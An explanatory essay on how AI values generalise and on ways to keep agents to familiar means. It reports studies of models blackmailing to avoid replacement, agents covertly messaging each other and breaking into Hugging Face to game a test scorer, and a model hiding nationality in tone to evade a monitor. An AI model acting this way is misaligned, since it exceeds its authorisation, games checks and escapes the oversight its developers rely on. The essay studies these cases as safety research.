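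### Training on reasons

Developers could try stating the reasons they want a model to learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, each on a different set of documents explaining the values it should have. Both sets described the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed the preferences without explaining them.

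The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect alone than when combined with the conversations.

The conversations were consistent with both values, and the stated reasons determined which one the model applied to new cases. This supports the third view's account of how a value could come to cover something unfamiliar. It doesn't show that the model extended the right value, since the researchers chose the reasons and could have deliberately taught it a different one.

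Other tests gave larger models a more serious choice. An AI that handles a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. Training on documents about the intended values, followed by examples of good behaviour in simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples with written-out reasoning but no documents cut the rate only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these examples, however, the second model did about as well without the documents.

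Li and colleagues then compared explaining the reasons for five rules with adding more detailed rules of the same total length. Both helped, but explanations did more to stop a model from reinterpreting its rules to justify something harmful. One model reinterpreted its rules this way 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behaved harmfully in 22% of tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

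The researchers reduced the rate to about 1% by training on examples in which the AI faced no temptation itself but advised a user who did. Training on examples close to the test took about 28 times as much text to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader set of tests, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to recognise a particular trap.

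The experiment doesn't cleanly compare reasons with examples. Before using the advice for training, the researchers had a model rewrite it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons given for it. The two studies share some authors and both come from Anthropic or its fellows programme, so neither is an independent check on the other.

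Anthropic reported that just over 2,000 simple examples, built from basic templates or public datasets, gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 nearly the same alignment scores as its usual training did.

One of Kutasov and colleagues' results seems to fit shard theory better. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is similar to Turner's example of a man who is kind everywhere except at one holiday home.

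Apart from the cheese experiment, these studies mostly measure whether a model refuses to use harmful means. A model could refuse to blackmail anyone and still count uploads in a way its developers would find absurd. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems.

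The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to obtain a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

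If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them joined the attack, and the share was lower if it launched more. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Once a few agents had found a way in, hundreds of others followed, so their decisions weren't independent. We therefore can't reliably estimate from this incident how often an agent working alone would do the same.

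Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they got the flag. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could get past this check, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

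METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
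| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but the first figure is consistent with the rest of its evidence. These agents behaved like Turner's evaluation-child, who exploits the mistakes in his mother's ratings. An agent that cared only about exploiting the specified weakness would have gained nothing by faking success on a task it believed was impossible.

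METR's finding is the best support here for the commenter's view, because capable planners did search for errors in a scoring process. But the scorer was a program outside the agents, and METR didn't find them searching for whatever their own value functions overrated. The person who replied could say that training rewarded agents for passing tests, so passing became a goal like any other, and fooling the scorer is a new way to reach a familiar outcome.

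In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith argued from earlier cases that AIs mostly misbehave for goals people can recognise, such as finishing a task. Passing a test is another such goal. He also complained that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, thought good behaviour had so far carried over to new situations fairly well, though not perfectly.

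Some agents risked their own scores to help the others. They ran experiments that could crash their own program, or left behind code that would report on the scorer after they had finished. Many of them expected to fail anyway because they thought the scorer would detect that they had already seen the flag. After pressure from others, one of these agents wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," although it still had a large budget left.

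These agents may have come to count other agents' successes as their own, which would be a new instance of the value. But an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to work together in some cases, so these agents may have learned this directly in training.

### What their reasoning stopped

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

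One exception was an agent that decided another was doing something malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using its stolen access. A third considered emailing a researcher from a hacked account to ask for a private dataset, and asked the other agents for permission. One of them vetoed the plan because it would involve manipulating a person, and the third agent dropped it.

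METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans to the misconduct, and none that alerted them. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed login details. Others saw no obvious way to contact anyone and didn't look for one.

The agents could also abandon a plan for practical reasons. One set up a risky experiment on the scorer, then worked out that it was already more than 90% sure of the answer and that the experiment had a considerable chance of ruining the agent's own task. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

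So reflection ruled out some plans, but which ones depended on what the agents gave weight to. The surgeon who refuses to kill his healthy patient gives his objection more weight than four additional lives. Most of these agents could state an objection to breaking into Hugging Face, but they gave it less weight than the chance of learning about a scorer. Similarly, the genie in Bensinger's story may understand exactly what people want without caring about it.

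The incident is consistent with Turner's view, because he never claimed that reflection would make an agent object to something its values didn't already oppose. But it weakens the hope that an agent clever enough to recognise misconduct will therefore avoid it.

METR's evidence also has a weakness. The researchers had six days to examine an enormous amount of text, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model involved in the attack, to read most of it. METR found that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about and sometimes made mistakes. The agents may therefore have been more deceptive than the report suggests. An agent's written reasoning can also leave out things that influenced its decision.

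The test conditions make the incident better evidence of what such agents will try when ordinary means fail and nothing blocks them than of what customers should expect. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. METR thinks these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The impossible tasks also pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

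### Familiar means without permission

A plan can be unauthorised without being surprising. Someone who steals a lifeboat to save lives is using a familiar method without permission. Legally paying for freezers to save lives is permitted, but the method is unfamiliar. News about AI agents that "escape" or "go rogue" is usually about agents acting without permission, and it may contain no evidence that they invented anything.

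Much of the Hugging Face attack seems to be the same kind of case as the stolen lifeboat, because human hackers have long used login details left exposed, and language models have presumably read about this many times. Even the message board was less surprising than it looks, because OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to METR, which cites an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, other companies' agents have improvised them too.

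The experiments on the scorer are a better candidate for a means the agents hadn't met in training. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use anything the scoring reveals. The message board made such experiments worthwhile because the information could reach agents that were still working. METR thinks even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results alone. If nothing like this happened in training, the agents combined familiar abilities into an unfamiliar plan, as the commenter said inventors do.

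Outsiders can't check whether the behaviour occurred in training, because OpenAI hasn't published the data. METR's investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. That would help show whether a model came up with a behaviour itself or learned it in training. For now, people who say that a commercial model's behaviour was absent from its training are usually guessing.

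ExploitGym also has a scorer that determines whether an answer counts, so even a plan that was certainly new would be little evidence of how an agent sets *w*.

### A direct test of a new instance

To test how a value extends to a new instance, researchers would have to offer an agent an outcome they know was absent from its training and measure how much the agent values it. They could do this in a simulated town, with a small language model that they train from scratch on text that does not mention uploads, ghosts or copied minds. They would publish the text so that anyone could check that these were absent.

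Each resident of the town would have a body and a mind, with memories, friends and plans. In training, every disaster would destroy both body and mind or neither, and agents would earn rewards for rescuing people. One group of agents would also read that rescues matter because they let people go on with their projects and friendships. A second group would read that rescues matter because living bodies deserve care, and a third would read no explanation.

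The researchers would then introduce a machine that keeps a resident's mind going after the body dies. The agent could either rescue ten residents in the ordinary way or save a larger number with the machine. If it switched to the machine when that number reached 20, it would be treating *w* as about 0.5. Before each choice, it would have to predict what would happen to the residents, because the measurement would be meaningless if the agent thought the machine healed their bodies. A matching test would offer a treatment that keeps the body alive but erases the mind.

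If *w* were high in the first group and low in the second, developers could use reasons to influence what a value covers in cases that training left out. If *w* varied widely between agents that differed only in their random starting settings, training would have left the answer to chance, much as the commenter feared. A *w* near zero in all three groups would suggest that agents like these stay with familiar outcomes whatever reasons they learn.

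Some of the agents should get extra time to reason before they choose. If this brought *w* closer to what their stated reasons imply, reflection would be helping them extend the value consistently. In another version, the agents would know how the machine worked, but nobody would mention that it could save anyone. Researchers could then compare how many agents thought of using it with how many accepted it when somebody offered.

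## Keeping an agent to familiar means, and the cost

An agent's own reasoning may fail to stop a surprising plan. Many of OpenAI's agents, for example, joined an attack that they had described as outside their task. Some researchers would therefore build a preference for familiar means into the agent rather than rely on its reflection, and accept that it will miss some good ideas.

### Choosing at random from good ordinary plans

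Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a design called a *quantilizer*. The agent's designers first describe ordinary behaviour by giving each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by its own score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, still favouring the more ordinary actions. *New paper* (2015), the announcement of the design by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. If people would hardly ever do that, a quantilizer will hardly ever do it either, however well the plan scores.

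Keeping only a tenth of the probability (*q* = 0.1) makes each remaining action ten times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour, so the expected harm grows at most tenfold. For any *q*, it grows by a factor of at most 1/*q*.

Take the million diamond histories and ten overrated fakes from the sampling example, and suppose that ordinary behaviour makes them all equally likely. A quantilizer always keeps the fakes, because they have the highest scores, but it also keeps many diamond histories:

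| Fraction kept (*q*) | Histories kept | Chance of a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 1,000,010 | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | about 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.00001 | about 10 | 100% |

Exponential sampling picked a fake 99.98% of the time, so *q* = 0.1 is a large improvement. But the table shows why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls quantilization risky. Designers can keep lowering *q* to improve performance, but each reduction raises the limit on harm, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly.

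*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains when the risk is worth taking. Let *k* be the average harm from ordinary behaviour that the agent's score leaves out. If a quantilizer picks from the best fraction *q* of ordinary plans, its true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose ordinary charity plans save 10 lives on average and do hidden harm worth half a life, so copying them is worth 9.5. If the best tenth save 20, a quantilizer that picks from them is worth at least 20 − 5 = 15. If the best hundredth save 30, picking from those is only guaranteed to be worth at least 30 − 50 = −20. If all ordinary plans score about the same, copying them is best.

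These guarantees depend on the score leaving out only harms. If some ordinary actions also do enormous good that the score misses, a quantilizer might discard them, and only plain copying of people is sure to do no worse than they do.

A quantilizer that makes each unusual step ten times as likely could also make a bad plan of six such steps a million times as likely. The agent might also build another agent that simply maximises its score. MIRI answered that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under its designers' description of ordinary behaviour. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something anyone could build.

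### Counting only close matches

Unlike a quantilizer, which limits the agent's actions, a *conservative concept* limits what the agent counts as a success. An agent with a conservative concept of saving a life counts only outcomes that closely match the rescues it learned from. Uploading doesn't, so the agent would treat *w*, the worth of an upload compared with an ordinary life saved, as zero. It would still count lives saved by a new vaccine, because those people go on living as usual.

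It is hard to decide what makes a match close. The maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line was matching by colour. A life-saving agent that matched by minds would accept uploads, however close a match it required. Designers could require every feature to match, but then the agent might not count a patient with the first artificial heart as a survivor.

An agent that gives uploads no weight might also delete a few thousand of them to free a computer for an ordinary rescue. Designers could prevent this by using a narrow concept for successes and a broad one for harms. Uploading someone would then not count as saving a life, but deleting an upload would count as a possible killing.

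### Deferring to someone else

An agent could ask about an unfamiliar plan instead of refusing it. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty surface and later finds a vase in the way. Its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Its designers could add vases to the training, but they can't add every object that might be on a counter.

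Plaut would train agents to recognise when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and take a safe action, such as doing nothing, until help comes. Since the agents decide when to ask, one person could supervise many of them. A badly motivated agent might choose not to ask, so Plaut would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective and able to learn it by asking.

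Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an idealised agent of this kind and proved how it would behave. It works like this:

1. The agent gives a probability to each of a great many world models, which predict rewards as well as events.
2. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total, such as 95%.
3. It judges each course of action by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and prefers the course whose worst case is best.
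4. It lets a mentor, who may be a person, choose instead if it guesses that the mentor could do sufficiently better, or if every course of action might be worthless.

"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. In the uploading example, one of the agent's models agrees with the truth about everything so far but predicts that all rewards will stop forever once an upload happens. Since no upload has happened, no experience counts against this model. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps considering the model, and because it judges actions by their worst case, it treats uploading as worthless. It will do something else or leave the choice to its mentor.

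The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability the agent initially gave the gloomy model. If that probability was one in 10,000, keeping the risk to 1% or less takes a β of at least 0.999999. The agent must then take almost every possibility seriously. It doesn't need a definition of a bad event, but without one it can't tell a disaster from a medical breakthrough.

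The agent does more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks the mentor less and less often. But we could compute what it should do only with a very simple set of models. Cohen and Hutter also point out that relying on a mentor to intervene is risky, because a person we might trust never to stumble into a complicated disaster might not recognise the steps leading to one.

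### Rewarding steps that an overseer understands

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if good rewards follow later, even if nobody understands why it helped. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes strengthening an action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, made without seeing the results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer. A strategy that the overseer doesn't understand isn't strengthened when it later succeeds.

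The team compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned up to one point for valid, correct tests and up to one more if the program passed them. Over ten runs, models given ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests and then bad programs that passed them. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

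In another task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers invented the applications so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, with only the nationality changed, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the applicant was Welsh and warned of an "extremely low margin" when the applicant was English. Over five runs, the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1. With MONA, the model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on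 its decisions.

The last task took place on a small grid containing two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned one point, each move subtracted 0.01, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could push both in. If scoring once takes 10 moves and the trick takes 30, the trick earns 1.70 points instead of 0.90. An agent trained with MONA and accurate estimates of later usefulness pushed in only one box. With less accurate estimates, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a planning distance at which they scored well without the trick.

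Preventing the cheating depended on the overseer not knowing the results. In a variant of the loan task, the estimates came from having a second, fixed model make the decision and measuring how well it did. The first model learned to influence the second through its tone, and the cheating returned.

MONA doesn't stop a trick that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. For longer tricks, it removes only the reward, so a model might still attempt them for other reasons.

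The method also excludes good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn. Winning is exactly defined in Go, so a baffling move that wins is a good one. But when the score might be wrong, people may not be able to tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or is exploiting an error. The team advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because the risks were still limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a naive version could leave agents unable to plan for the long term at all.

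### The objection from vaccination

A common objection to such filters is that they would have excluded vaccination when it was new. In 1796, Edward Jenner took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and put it into cuts on the arm of a healthy eight-year-old boy. He later deliberately exposed the boy to smallpox. Few people would have thought of this, and nobody could then explain why it worked.

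The table shows how the proposals would treat the three kinds of surprising plan. The last column concerns an agent that plans by predicting its own future verdicts, because an agent that judges the predicted facts already has no reason to deceive itself.

| Proposal | New route, such as a new vaccine | New instance, such as an upload | Self-deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | At most 1/*q* times as likely as under ordinary behaviour | Same limit | Same limit |
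| Conservative concept | Allowed | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Pessimistic agent | Probably only after the mentor does it | Probably only after the mentor does it | Probably only after the mentor does it |
| Asking for help | A person decides, if the agent notices that the plan is new | Same | Same |
| MONA | Rewarded if the overseer sees the use of each step | Rewarded if the overseer also counts uploads as lives | Not rewarded, unless the overseer is fooled too |

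So the objection doesn't apply to conservative concepts. Defenders of the other proposals can reply that the filter restricts only the agent. Jenner could still have tried his idea, and a pessimistic agent whose mentor had vaccinated someone would have a precedent. This reply is good as long as people can find the best new ideas themselves, but it is weaker if we want AI to find cures that people would miss.

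Defenders can also accept the loss to avoid something worse. Suppose each good surprising plan would save 10 lives and each disastrous one would kill 10,000 people. Blocking all surprising plans is worthwhile if more than about one in 1,000 is disastrous. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it may rise as agents become more capable.

Steven Byrnes doubts that the world could safely rely on such caution. He expects that competing with out-of-control AIs, or preventing them, will require AIs that invent unusual strategies and carry them out on their own. That would rule out any method that keeps an agent to familiar behaviour, so safety would have to come from the agent's values.

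### Correcting an agent too little or too much

In 2025, Byrnes described a dilemma for anyone trying to shape those wants. He imagines an AI that learns by improving its world model and by adjusting its desires to fit the rewards it receives. If the AI never stops adjusting its desires, they come to fit even the mistakes in the rewards. An AI rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to force them to approve.

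Designers could stop adjusting an AI's desires while they still look good. But the AI will keep learning about the world and will have to apply an old desire to cases that nobody considered. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants "human flourishing", which is a loose set of associations. A new technology may fit some of them perfectly and others terribly. A person would think it over and consult their social instincts again, but the AI might choose almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

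Uploading presents the same dilemma. Further correction would push *w* towards whatever earns approval, even if the agent earns it by misleading people. Without further correction, *w* depends on which associations the agent had formed when training stopped.

People can sometimes block part of this learning and let the rest continue. Byrnes has never tried smoking because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. He also suggests that people learn compassion in company but don't unlearn it when alone, which would explain why most don't learn to cheat absent friends. He offers no general method for doing this in an AI. One reader replied that models like Claude already reason fairly sensibly about strange cases, using moral ideas from human writing. Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine, but expects imitation of people to matter less as developers rely more on rewards.

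Carlsmith thinks that a safe agent's desires don't have to be exactly right. He distinguishes the outcomes an agent pursues from its reasons for rejecting certain actions, such as lying or resisting shutdown. A small error in a long-term goal can be disastrous, because the agent searches for whatever satisfies the goal best. Rejecting lies doesn't require an agent to search for the most honest action possible. In the same way, a program can recognise most pictures of cats even if the most cat-like picture it could produce would look bizarre.

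He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases. Such an AI is dangerous only if it meets a situation where the two differ in a way that lets it do serious harm.

This kind of filter ignores whether a plan is familiar. It would stop a life-saver from stealing a lifeboat but not from openly paying for freezers or inventing a vaccine. It therefore rules out fewer useful plans than a preference for the familiar does, but it leaves *w* as training happened to set it.

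Carlsmith admits that the filter could fail. A capable agent may find a harmful plan that involves no lying. Its objection to lying may also be too weak, as the agents' objections to attacking Hugging Face apparently were. But an objection with unlimited weight could make the agent obsessed with avoiding any chance of a lie. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs with alien motives to refuse power over people, and would want to stop relying on them as soon as possible.

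### Who decides what is familiar

Whether vaccination was unfamiliar in 1796 depends on how one describes it. Putting matter from a cow disease into a child was strange. But English doctors had for decades deliberately infected people with smallpox to protect them from it, so giving a healthy child a mild infection to prevent a worse one was common practice. A filter that used the second description would have let Jenner proceed. It might also allow a dangerous plan that could be described in equally familiar terms.

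Designers choose what counts as ordinary behaviour when they set up a quantilizer, and *Embedded Agency* asks where they could get a trustworthy description of it. If they drew it from customers of the companies that freeze heads, paying for freezers would count as ordinary. A description of today's behaviour will also become outdated, and a familiar action can become dangerous when the world changes.

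An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations must first recognize them, and it can fail to do so in the cases that matter. Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a coin to reach the end of the level. When an agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. Established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut suspects that moving a small yellow coin is too subtle a change for these methods to detect.

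Two simple rules for asking for help did best. Under one, the agent asked when it had no strong preference for any action. Under the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at every moment, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level took. The second rule worked only because running past the coin does no harm, which leaves time for help to arrive, so it would not help an agent that did damage straight away.

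Even a good detector would send people many unnecessary questions. Suppose agents make 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The supervisor would get about 109 questions a day, only nine of them about unfamiliar cases, and the detector would miss one unfamiliar case. Lowering the threshold would catch more unfamiliar cases but also flag more familiar ones, and a supervisor who spends all day answering questions about routine cases may approve the important one without reading it.

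With MONA, the overseer makes the judgement and the agent learns the overseer's view of *w*, which can also be wrong. An overseer may reward every step towards uploading after reading a persuasive book about it, or reward none because they find the idea disgusting.
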